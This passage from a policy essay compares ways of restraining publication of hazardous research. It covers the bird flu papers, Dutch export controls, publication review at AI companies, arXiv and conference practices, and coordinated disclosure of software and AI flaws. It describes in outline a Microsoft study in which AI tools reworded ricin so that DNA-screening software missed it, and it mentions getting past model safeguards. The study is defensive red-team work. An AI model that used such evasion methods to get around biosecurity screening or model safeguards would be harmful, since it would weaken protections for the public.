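CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012) describes a leaked letter in which one of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused officials of choosing the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse its earlier advice. The members had other reasons to change their minds, including the new data and the collapse of the restricted-access plan. But officials also had an interest in ending an awkward international dispute, and a board that depends on government for its briefings can't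 easily show that it reached its own conclusion.

The National Institutes of Health, which had funded the research, endorsed publication on 20 April. The papers came out in May and June 2012, about half a year after the board's request. The delay achieved something by Keim's standard, because it produced a wide debate and a pause in the experiments. The board also advised against adding further information that would help someone make a virus both lethal and airborne.

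### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also restricted Fouchier. It had no law for stopping a scientific paper, so it used export controls intended to prevent the spread of weapons. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012), a minister told parliament in a March letter that Fouchier needed a permit to send the details outside the European Union. Fouchier at first vowed to publish without one, but he eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the permit on 27 April.

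This review was compulsory, regardless of how the American board described its own advice. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without permission, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). His employer challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in 2015, holding that there had been no case to hear because Fouchier had already received his licence. It did not decide whether the government had been right.

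The rules were awkward to apply to science. They exempted fundamental research, and Fouchier sometimes described his work as fundamental and sometimes as a way to prevent bird flu. A Dutch scientist publishing in a Dutch journal formally needed no licence, even though foreign readers could see the paper within minutes. Fouchier had also described his first results at a conference in Malta before anyone asked him to get a licence.

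Koos van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, told Arms Control Law about a proposal much closer to the D-Notice system. He and other experts wanted a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The scientists would keep the main responsibility, and the commission would supply the security knowledge they lacked. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy regretted the decision, and van der Bruggen pointed out that neither office was independent of government.

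The Netherlands had adopted a code of conduct for biosecurity in 2007, and Fouchier sat on the code's advisory board. He believed his experiments complied with it. Van der Bruggen thought the code could make scientists think about the dangers, but that they could not use it to determine whether a particular experiment was acceptable.

### From advice about papers to bans on funding

The bird flu dispute convinced American officials that review should begin before a paper is finished. In March 2012 the government introduced regular reviews of research that it funded or carried out on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. From 2014 to 2017 it paused funding for some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and in 2024 it replaced its oversight rules again.

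President Trump ordered a stricter approach in May 2025, and the White House approved the resulting policy on 20 July 2026. It replaced the 2024 rules, according to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a pathogen new and more harmful abilities. A government board will review proposals that might involve such research. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. For now it applies only to research with federal support, but officials will consider new rules or laws for private research.

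The new policy is also much broader than its predecessors. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules applied to a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy considers the possible consequences of the research. According to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), it bans funding for seven kinds of experiment, and researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for five years. About 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

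Even some supporters of tighter rules dislike the wording. 虎嗅网 quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime advocate of stricter oversight, as saying the policy could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought it would discourage infectious disease research in general. Vague wording does more damage here than in a D-Notice, because a scientist who misjudges a funding ban could lose a laboratory, while an editor who is unsure what a notice means can ask the Secretary and ignore the answer.

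The policy places fewer restrictions on AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that an interagency group will monitor developments where AI and biology meet, but that the policy does not ban funding for biological research that uses AI. A funding ban would have limited effect on frontier labs, which pay for most of their research with private money.

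### Why fission was different

The table compares the cases at the point when scientists agreed to some form of review.

| | Fission, 1940 | Cryptography, 1981 | Bird flu, 2011–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Other physicists | The NSA, under a plan from an academic group | The US government, advised by an expert board |
| Size of field | Small enough to review by post | A few dozen researchers | Two research groups, in a large worldwide field |
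| Shared threat | Nazi Germany | Disputed | A pandemic, but experts disagreed about whether publishing would help prevent it |
| Cost to authors | Years of delay, with later credit promised | Usually a short review | About six months' delay, and possibly the loss of their methods |
| Outlets | A few journals, one of them dominant | Journals and conferences, later the internet | Two journals |
| Foreign publication | War had stopped most of it | Outside the NSA's control | One author subject to Dutch export law |
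| Outcome | Papers withheld, some until after the war | Two of about 46 papers raised concerns | Both papers published with their methods |

Having few outlets made review easier but did not guarantee success. The bird flu board had to persuade only two journals, and both were willing to cooperate. Its plan failed because so many people had a legitimate use for the missing details. This was less of a problem for fission, because in 1940 an American physicist could hardly argue that publishing a reactor calculation would protect the public from Germany.

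Breit also reduced *G*, the gain from publishing at once, by offering authors a dated record of their discovery and public thanks later, so they gave up fairly little by staying silent. The cryptographers mostly lost a little time. Fouchier stood to lose the methods section of the most important paper of his career, and got very little in return. An AI committee could copy Breit's idea at almost no cost by certifying the date of a withheld result, although that would matter less to a company that wanted to sell the result than to a scientist who wanted credit for it.

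Scientists' responses also depended on who asked. Joliot ignored two refugees, but American physicists listened to Breit, a colleague with a position in the National Academy of Sciences. Cryptographers were warier of the NSA, which had refused to tell Hellman what worried it and would benefit from their silence. This suggests that respected researchers should make an AI committee's requests, even if officials supply some of the reasons.

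The lack of foreign competition is the hardest condition to reproduce. Breit started his plan after the war had closed off most foreign publication, and he never had to win over a laboratory like Joliot's. AI researchers in the United States, Europe and China are still publishing, and many of them can post a preprint without an editor's approval. They are in much the same position as the physicists of April 1939, except that there are far more of them.

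## Who decides today whether hazardous AI research is published?

Managers at AI companies decide what their researchers may publish. University researchers usually decide for themselves, because they can post a paper on arXiv before any journal or conference has reviewed it. Many researchers work in both settings, and company papers often end up on arXiv too.

### How companies review papers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading articles, so at first it released only a small version. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model that November. A staged release lets a developer see what people do with a weak model before giving them a stronger one. But OpenAI was itself judging the danger of its own work and deciding what to publish, and some researchers suspected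 a publicity stunt.

Such suspicions are hard to settle because a company might withhold a result to prevent harm, to avoid helping a competitor or to protect its reputation. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper from a non-profit that brings AI companies and researchers together, noted that some companies already reviewed papers internally but rarely published the details. It also found safety concerns hard to tell apart from trade secrecy.

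The best-known recent example is Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory based in Britain. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish, and that the company wanted to protect its edge in AI. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, managers held some papers back for up to six months and blocked others. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that the withheld work included results in which Google's models did worse and research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

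Protecting a competitive edge and avoiding bad publicity from a poor result are not safety reasons for withholding research. A six-month wait also suits trade secrets better than most dangers, because a training technique loses commercial value as competitors catch up, while instructions for making a toxin remain about as dangerous. Software flaws are an exception, since the supplier may fix them during the wait.

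Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, left DeepMind partly because of its process for approving publications. In *Career Update* (2025), he wrote that approval had become considerably harder to get since he joined Google in 2018, and that he had kept publishing only by pushing papers through regardless of the rules. He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and he said DeepMind's leaders did not share that belief. He chose not to detail his complaints, so readers can't tell whether his managers were worried about attackers, competitors or bad publicity.

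Carlini moved to Anthropic. As he understood it, the company keeps secret its methods for training the best models but publishes safety research, because safety should not be a competitive advantage. This distinction is sensible, but Anthropic decides how to classify its own work, and some work fits both categories. Carlini admitted that he had received assurances other people might not get, and he advised against trusting any company completely.

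One way to tell the motives apart is to ask who may see the part of a paper that a company withholds. If the danger is real, the company should want defenders to see that part, including those who work for competitors. A company guarding a trade secret would keep it from competitors above all, while a company avoiding embarrassment would worry more about customers and reporters. An outside adviser who had read the paper could ask the managers this directly.

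Commercial secrecy also changes the holding-back condition, because it can make *G*, the gain from publishing, negative. Suppose *G* is −2 for a company with no official contacts to please and no legal risk. The company would then withhold the result even if it gave no weight to the harm. If an AI committee advised it to stay silent, it would agree, and the committee would record a high compliance rate even though its advice had changed nothing. Sometimes it would be more useful for the committee to advise that a result is safe to publish.

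Besides deciding what their scientists may publish about dangerous subjects, companies decide how much information users can get from their models. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes how selected institutions can get more detailed answers in dual-use areas of biology than other users get. Institutions must already have a service agreement with OpenAI, which considers their biosafety, security and planned work before choosing among them. OpenAI still blocks answers related to weapons and monitors for abuse.

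### What arXiv checks

arXiv does look at papers before posting them, but not for danger. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, a page of guidance on arXiv's website, hundreds of volunteer experts check that submissions are in the right subject area and are likely to interest professional researchers. If a paper looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up.

arXiv's moderators may reject work that contains no original research, misrepresents its data or uses grossly offensive pictures, among other reasons. The examples arXiv gives do not include the risk of misuse, and its description of the moderators' job does not include checking for it. But the list is not exhaustive, and arXiv reserves the right to decline anything, so a moderator who recognised a recipe for a nerve agent could presumably report it.

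Once arXiv has announced a paper, it considers removal requests only if the submitter had no legal right to license the paper. It would therefore not consider a request from a scientist who realises a day later that the appendix is dangerous.

arXiv has tightened its rules four times in about a year, each time because of low-quality work. Gault (2026) describes the sequence. In late 2025 it stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science. In January 2026 it began to require new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, where an academic email address had previously been enough. In May it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI slop. The evidence has to be "incontrovertible", as CERN Courier (2026) reports, such as references to papers that do not exist.

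The fourth change came on 1 October 2026, when arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month and three active submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Monthly submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers had also produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors was taking up far too much of the moderators' time, which could delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

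The cap does not prevent misuse, since someone who posts one dangerous paper a year never comes near it. Screening every paper would also be hard. At two minutes each, September's papers would take about 1,345 hours to read, which is more than eight people working full time for a month. By comparison, the British Secretary's office handles about two requests a week.

Screening would also produce many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one paper in 10,000 contains something a notice should cover, and that a quick reader wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a month like September, the reader would flag about 400 harmless papers and at most four dangerous ones. A committee could hardly ask 400 authors a month to wait for an expert review. It would have to rely mainly on authors to come forward, as the British system relies on editors.

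### What the conferences ask

The three best-known machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, ask authors about harm. In 2020 NeurIPS required a statement on each paper's broader impact. The next year it introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and effects on society. Its reviewers can also refer a paper to separate ethics reviewers. ICLR adopted a code of ethics for its 2021 conference and invited authors to add an ethics statement. By 2024 ICML required an impact statement, but it suggested a stock sentence for authors with nothing particular to report, so an author could comply without considering misuse.

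These questions may also come after the paper is public, because all three conferences let authors post on arXiv before review ends. A conference that rejected a hazardous paper could keep it off the programme and deny its authors some prestige, but anyone who wanted the method might have downloaded it months earlier.

There is little public evidence that machine learning conferences reject papers because someone could misuse them. The closest case in the Partnership on AI white paper concerns a study that claimed to predict criminality from photographs of faces. In 2020 a university press release said that Springer would soon publish it. A large group of researchers wrote an open letter asking Springer to withdraw the offer, and Springer replied that the paper had only been considered for a conference, whose organisers had rejected it. The critics objected to the whole line of research rather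 than to a dangerous detail in it. They also objected as publicly as they could, which works against bad science but would be a poor way to handle instructions for making a toxin.

### Six recommendations from 2021

The white paper came out in May 2021, after two years of meetings with researchers and others. It made two recommendations to each of three groups: individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. The table compares these recommendations with what has happened since.

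| Recommendation | Adoption |
|---|---|
| Authors should report a paper's contribution and motivation, its likely consequences and the computing power used | Partial. The NeurIPS checklist, announced a few weeks earlier, covers some of this |
| Researchers should make it normal to discuss consequences | Hard to measure |
| Research leaders should review consequences early in a project | Unclear. Companies review finished papers, partly for commercial reasons |
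| Research leaders should commend people who point out harms | Doubtful. Carlini found it harder to publish on security flaws |
| Peer reviewers should judge how well authors have considered consequences | Partial. All three conferences have asked about harm in some form |
| A separate group of experts should assess risky papers and look for safer ways to publish them | Rare. NeurIPS has ethics reviewers, and a team led by Microsoft set up a fuller process for one paper |

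Partnership on AI kept the last two recommendations separate because authors will describe fewer dangers if reviewers can reject a paper for the dangers it describes. It wanted ordinary reviewers to judge only whether the authors had thought seriously about harm, and other people to decide whether the paper was safe to publish.

An honest account of how research could be misused can also give bad actors ideas. Partnership on AI suggested that authors might submit this discussion privately with the paper and omit it from the published version. Conferences that print impact statements make the discussion public, which is harmless when the statement is boilerplate but riskier when it is thorough.

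The organisation also raised two ideas much closer to a D-Notice committee, though neither has yet been put into practice. It encouraged AI researchers to consider a body like the NSABB, the American board that advised on the bird flu papers. It doubted how effective that board had been, however, and noted that other countries would need their own. It also proposed a pool of experts who would advise on difficult publication decisions and sign non-disclosure agreements, so that companies need not fear leaks to competitors.

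Without such help, a careful researcher can easily lose out. Partnership on AI imagined a company that delays a release to work on safeguards while a competitor launches a similar system without any. It also imagined a scientist who keeps a discovery quiet and gets no credit, because there is nowhere to register a finding without publishing it, and a conference that rejects a paper because its authors responsibly withheld their data. Something very similar happened to a team at Microsoft a few years later.

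### The toxin paper

In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. They wanted to know whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein so that companies that make DNA to order would not recognise it.

DNA companies are an important safeguard because a protein designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it, and the usual first step is to order the DNA that encodes it. The companies check who the customer is and compare the order with known dangerous sequences. Horvitz and Wittmann used AI tools to change the building blocks of ricin, a well-known poison, while trying to preserve its shape, which largely determines what a protein does. This was a little like rewording a stolen essay to get it past a plagiarism checker. According to The Tech's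 *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), they sent the results to four DNA companies, and virtually all of the potentially harmful sequences passed.

Horvitz said in a Microsoft podcast that they then quietly showed the paper to a few trusted contacts, including some in government. One official who saw it was Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, which advises the American president. Horvitz told The Tech that McKelvey came to the workshop, held the paper and said, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

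The team took the advice. For ten months it worked confidentially with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to find and close gaps in the screening software. Jacob Beal, whose employer RTX BBN makes one of the programs, found that this program searched for long stretches of DNA that matched a known toxin. The AI tools had broken up those stretches but kept the parts that mattered most to the protein's structure, so the program could search for those parts instead. The updated programs caught almost all of the potentially hazardous sequences.

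Nobody had made the proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been poisonous. More fixes will probably follow, since much of the same team returned to the subject in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026).

The team posted a preprint in December 2024 but still had to decide how much of the data and code to publish in a journal. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a discussion with government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything published so that others could check and build on the work, and some wanted restraint. The team submitted a cautious version to *Science*, which rejected it because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, because that version was meant to stop bad actors from reproducing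 it.

The solution was managed access: the paper is public, but readers have to apply for the sensitive material behind it. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, holds that material and sorts it into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the working software. Applicants must give their name, employer and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on. IBBIS can release material once it is no longer dangerous, and another trusted organisation will take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the arrangement indefinitely.

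*Science* accepted this and published the paper on 2 October 2025. Microsoft believes it was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access for handling dangerous information.

So the researchers, the journal and the IBBIS committee each made some of the decisions, and no government ordered any of them. The researchers decided to wait, on an official's advice, and chose what to restrict after hearing from experts who could not overrule them. The journal could refuse the paper and did so once, although it wanted more detail. The IBBIS committee now decides who sees the restricted material.

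### Why it worked this time

Before publication, the Microsoft team settled the practical questions about access that had defeated the bird flu board's similar plan. Its problem was also easier, because those who most needed the results were a limited number of DNA companies and software makers rather than health officials in many countries. Several of these companies and software makers already had the results because they had helped produce them.

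Managed access also meant that authors lost much less by holding back. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paper in *Science* is worth 10 to its authors, *h* is 6, *q* is one half, and the authors have no official contacts or legal risk to consider. The left side of the holding-back condition is then 3. If the journal insists on the full method, the authors can withhold it only by giving up the paper, so *G* is 10 and they publish everything. If the journal accepts managed access, they keep nearly all the credit, so *G* falls to perhaps 1 and they hold the full method back. An AI committee might achieve more by persuading journals to accept managed access than by appealing to each author's conscience.

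It is less clear how much protection the restrictions provide. The protein tools were open-source, and anyone can learn from the published paper that the method worked, so a competent biologist could presumably rebuild much of it. The restrictions would still slow that person down, which helps somewhat if the DNA companies keep improving their software.

IBBIS, which holds the data, is also not entirely independent of the people who produced it. Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS among the contributors, alongside staff of DNA companies and makers of screening software, and Microsoft paid for the endowment. Such ties need not disqualify IBBIS, since the Ministry of Defence pays the British Secretary's salary. But a scientist who wanted to use the data to show that the screening still fails would be asking a body with close ties to the people who fixed it.

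Microsoft presents the arrangement as a model for other fields, including those beyond biology, and some of it should transfer. Crook and Pannu (2026) propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for the data used to train biological AI models, and note that more than 100 researchers at a recent conference had endorsed controls on such data. With agreed levels, each team would not have to invent its own. Partnership on AI had suggested sorting AI research by risk in a similar way, modelled on the safety levels for biology laboratories.

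Other parts are harder to copy. The team knew whom to warn, because someone runs the screening software and can change it. Partnership on AI pointed out that realistic fake video has no equivalent, because it exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which nobody can patch. There is no patch for a cheap way to train powerful models either. The team could also wait nearly two years for its *Science* paper and endow a charity, neither of which a doctoral student could do.

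### Who could an adviser ring?

The protein paper is the closest AI research has come to a D-Notice, because the researchers took an official's advice about the details and still told the public that the screening had failed. However, neither they nor the researchers who studied AI-driven worms had a standing adviser. Horvitz knew people in government, but most researchers with a worrying result would not know whom to ask, and McKelvey's successors may not think it is their job to answer.

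Frontier labs would be the easiest publishers for a committee to deal with, because each has managers who can delay or stop a paper. The British system assumes that editors want to publish and need a reason not to. Managers at an AI company may prefer not to publish, so an adviser would have to avoid giving them a respectable excuse for secrecy unrelated to a paper's hazards. Their control is also imperfect if researchers as determined as Carlini can get papers published despite their objections.

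Editors at journals like *Science* can negotiate with authors over details, but much AI research is never submitted to a journal. Machine learning conferences also have people who could take advice about a paper, but often only after it is public.

arXiv has nobody in the role. Its moderators see a paper before the public does, and a slow week might even leave time for a phone call, but they are volunteers making quick checks on tens of thousands of papers a month. For an academic preprint, then, the author is the only editor, and a committee could help only if that author thought to ask before uploading it.

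## Why do security researchers delay publishing software flaws?

Security researchers delay publishing a flaw so that the people who maintain the software can fix it before attackers learn about it. This practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, is mostly voluntary, and even direct competitors follow it. On 30 October 2026, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, privately reported flaws in macOS to Apple. Apple has until 28 January 2027 before Project Zero publishes the details, according to *Reporting Transparency*, the team's public list of such reports.

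Someone who finds a software flaw can usually consult the company or group of volunteers that maintains the program, while a researcher about to post a paper on arXiv often has nobody to consult.

### From private report to publication

The finder first privately sends the vendor (whoever is responsible for the software) a detailed description of the flaw and the date when the finder will publish it. The vendor checks the report, writes a fix, called a patch, and sends it to users. The finder then publishes the details so that other people can test the patch and look for similar flaws.

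Project Zero changed its terms on 13 November 2026. According to Silvanovich (2026) in *Policy and Disclosure*, the team now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw. The wait will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. The team may publish sooner if the vendor asks or if somebody else has already revealed the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days, according to an FAQ that Project Zero (2019) has kept up to date. Longer waits are rare, but the team allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

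Someone who finds a flaw and needs help can go to a coordinating body such as CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. It may choose another date if attackers are using the flaw or if the repair requires changing a technical standard. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, when a vendor never replies, the centre tries to warn other companies that build the faulty software into their products, sends the vendor a reminder, and publishes.

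Like the D-Notice Secretary, CERT/CC carries messages between two sides that may not trust each other. But the Secretary has no deadline to enforce and never publishes the story himself.

### Why finders and vendors keep to it

The finder loses little by waiting. The delay lasts a few months at most, after which the finder can publish everything, and CERT/CC credits the finder by name unless asked not to. The gain from publishing at once, *G* in the holding-back condition, is therefore small. The physicists who held back fission papers under Breit's scheme also kept the credit, but some of them waited for years.

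The vendor has a reason to hurry because the finder will publish whether or not the flaw is fixed. For more than a decade, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date, which is what some people still mean by "coordinated" disclosure. Many repairs took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Vendors did much better after Google's Project Zero team began setting deadlines. The team had counted 2,131 flaws by July 2025, and vendors had patched 95.5% of them before the details came out.

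That figure probably overstates the benefit to users. Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix the flaws it reports before those reported without a deadline, so part of the improvement may have come from delaying fixes for flaws that others reported.

It also helps that Google gives rivals and friends the same terms. Project Zero had extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, and it says it reports flaws in Google's own products through the same procedure an outsider would use. British newspapers in 1912 wanted equal treatment for a similar reason.

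A D-Notice puts no such pressure on officials. If a department persuades an editor not to mention a weak fence at an airfield, it has no deadline for mending the fence. The Afghan super-injunction lasted far longer than the ministry had expected. An AI committee could avoid some of this by setting an expiry date for its advice and asking whoever benefits from the silence what they will do before then.

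### Missed deadlines and unpatched computers

Vendors sometimes fail to patch a flaw before the disclosure deadline. Google caused controversy when it published flaws that Apple and Microsoft had not fixed in time. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reported that Google then added a 14-day grace period for vendors with a patch nearly ready. Vendors adapted, and CyberScoop reported that none missed the deadline in 2021. The new policy abolishes the grace period.

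Project Zero has long argued that publishing a few unrepaired flaws hardly helps attackers. One flaw is usually only part of a working attack, and people skilled enough to build the rest could probably find another flaw themselves. This argument was reasonable when building the rest took a lot of expert work, but it is weaker now that AI can do some of that work.

A patch also protects only the people who install it, and attackers can work out the original flaw by studying what the patch changes. Project Zero used to wait up to 30 days after a patch before publishing, to give users time to install it. Silvanovich now considers that pause pointless because AI lets attackers work out the flaw almost immediately.

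Security researchers disagree about whom else to tell before a flaw is published. CERT/CC may inform trusted experts, other vendors and operators of critical infrastructure. Project Zero normally refuses to tell third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. An AI committee would face the same choice when deciding how widely to consult about a dangerous paper. Merkle's encryption paper, for example, leaked through an outside reviewer.

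### China's two-day rule

China has made part of the process compulsory. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) describes regulations that took effect in September 2021. Companies doing business in China must report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. Researchers may not publish a flaw before a patch is available unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not publish code that demonstrates the attack. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, gives the 48-hour limit as current law.

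The ministry passes the reports to China's national computer emergency team, whose partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that this service uses flaws submitted to the government for espionage. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese state hackers were using more previously unknown flaws and that the rule was a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

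The rule can also affect people outside China. If a British researcher privately reports a flaw to a company that sells software there, the company may have to tell the ministry within two days, long before it has a patch. The researcher may not know this has happened.

An intelligence service that can exploit software flaws has the same kind of conflict of interest that the NSA had over encryption. Researchers might therefore refuse to send dangerous results to an AI committee unless they knew which agencies would read them. Rules that require companies to report dangerous AI capabilities to governments raise the same worry.

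### More flaws than people can fix

AI has made flaws much easier to find. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year. The CVE list, the standard public catalogue of flaws, gained 93,450 entries in 2026 up to 9 November, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck could trace only 442 of them, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, and knew of attacks using two of those 442.

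If one AI model can find a flaw, another probably can too, so the flaw is less likely to stay secret for 90 days. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 0.1% chance of finding the same flaw each day. Over 90 days, the chance is about 9%. If AI raises the daily chance to 1%, the chance is about 60% over 90 days, or 26% over 30. A shorter deadline helps if it makes vendors patch faster. If they still need 90 days, publishing after 30 days gives every attacker the details two months before the patch.

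Attackers can leave little time to patch a flaw. In August 2026, researchers at a Californian company used an OpenAI model to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and told PHP's developers. Attempts to exploit it began before the patch came out, according to InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an essay by Chang Che. A week after the flaw became public, operators had patched more than a quarter of the vulnerable services in the United States but only 4% in China.

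Project Zero is shortening its deadline in stages because vendors objected to a sudden change. They warned that attackers would learn of unrepaired flaws, and that vendors might repair the flaws Project Zero reports ahead of more serious ones or stop trying to meet the deadline. Anthropic is moving faster. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's wait from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports it sends in January 2027.

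Anthropic sends a great many reports of software flaws. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to its Mythos model so they can find flaws in important software. The company also searches open-source programs itself and records its findings in a public ledger.

In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) describes a critical review of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, the people who look after a program. Another 1,654 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

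Anthropic's own summary for the same date is more favourable, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched. The ledger may lag because the company waits some weeks after a patch before releasing details. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and repair in their own products. Many of the reports were also recent, since the ledger had gained more than 4,600 entries in two months. Even by Anthropic's count, maintainers had patched only about one in eight reported flaws.

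Checking the reports takes skilled people too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company's models had found over 29,000 possible flaws and that people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. The company has since sent many unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

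Anthropic has not always kept to its own 90-day deadline. VulnCheck noticed in June that ten findings had passed it without publication. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it had still not published some serious flaws that were past the deadline, and it gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. This may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but vendors will take a deadline less seriously if the finder lets it pass.

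An AI committee could borrow one idea from the ledger. Anthropic lists each unpublished finding as a hash, a string of characters calculated from the finding's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once the details are public, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the hash. A scientist could post a hash of a withheld result and later prove they had the result by that date, without showing it to anyone in the meantime.

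### Who could repair a dangerous AI finding?

A fixed delay works for software because the danger shrinks during the wait. If 1,000 hospitals use a flawed program and 900 of them install the patch within 90 days, publishing the flaw then endangers 100 hospitals instead of 1,000. A recipe for a new toxin is about as dangerous after 90 days as it was at the start, because no vendor can issue a patch that protects people from it.

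The table applies this test to several kinds of AI finding.

| Finding | Who could reduce the danger | What a fixed delay achieves |
|---|---|---|
| A question that gets past the safeguards of one company's online model | That company | Time to block it |
| A weakness that several companies' online models share | All of those companies | Time for each to act, if nobody leaks it |
| A way to get a toxin's DNA past screening | Makers of the screening software | Time to update the software |
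| A way to remove an open-weight model's safeguards | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Mostly postponement |
| A design for a new toxin | No single vendor | Mostly postponement |
| A much cheaper way to train powerful models | Nobody | Postponement |

Delaying publication helps only if someone can use the time to reduce the harm. Vaccine developers could use a few months' warning of a dangerous virus, which was part of the case for delaying the bird flu papers. A committee would need to find out who could use the delay before it chose a date. If nobody could, a 90-day wait would only postpone the harm, and the committee should consider asking the author to omit the dangerous detail or restrict access to it.

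When an AI method finds software flaws, its inventors have a good reason to delay publication until vendors have patched them. But after publication, attackers as well as defenders will be able to use the method to find new flaws, and no deadline can prevent that.

A weakness in one company's model is the best candidate for a fixed delay, because the company can change the model on its own servers and every user gets the new version at once, without installing a patch. Like a software patch, the repair may be incomplete, and a slightly different question might still get past it.

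If the weakness affects several companies, someone has to tell them all. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that AI developers tell one another about significant risks and ways to reduce them, as is done in software disclosure. A coordinating body like CERT/CC could notify the companies for an outside researcher who has no contacts there.

The researcher would also need a deadline, because a company told about an embarrassing weakness may prefer that nobody else ever hears of it. Anthropic supports the right of people who find flaws in its own services to publish them, but asks them to tell nobody until it gives written permission. It sets no time limit on that request, although its new policy gives other vendors 30 or 45 days. VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out joining any programme that tries to control the firm's work in this way, and gives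 vendors 120 days with no extensions.

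## What law would stand behind an AI notice?

A British editor who rejects a D-Notice still has to consider the Official Secrets Act, but a company or academic who rejected an AI notice would usually have less to fear. The laws a government could use against a publisher who refuses voluntary advice (the legal backstop) mostly protect the state's own secrets, which don't include a private laboratory's results. Releasing a powerful new model is riskier, as two American companies found in June 2026.

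### Britain protects its own secrets

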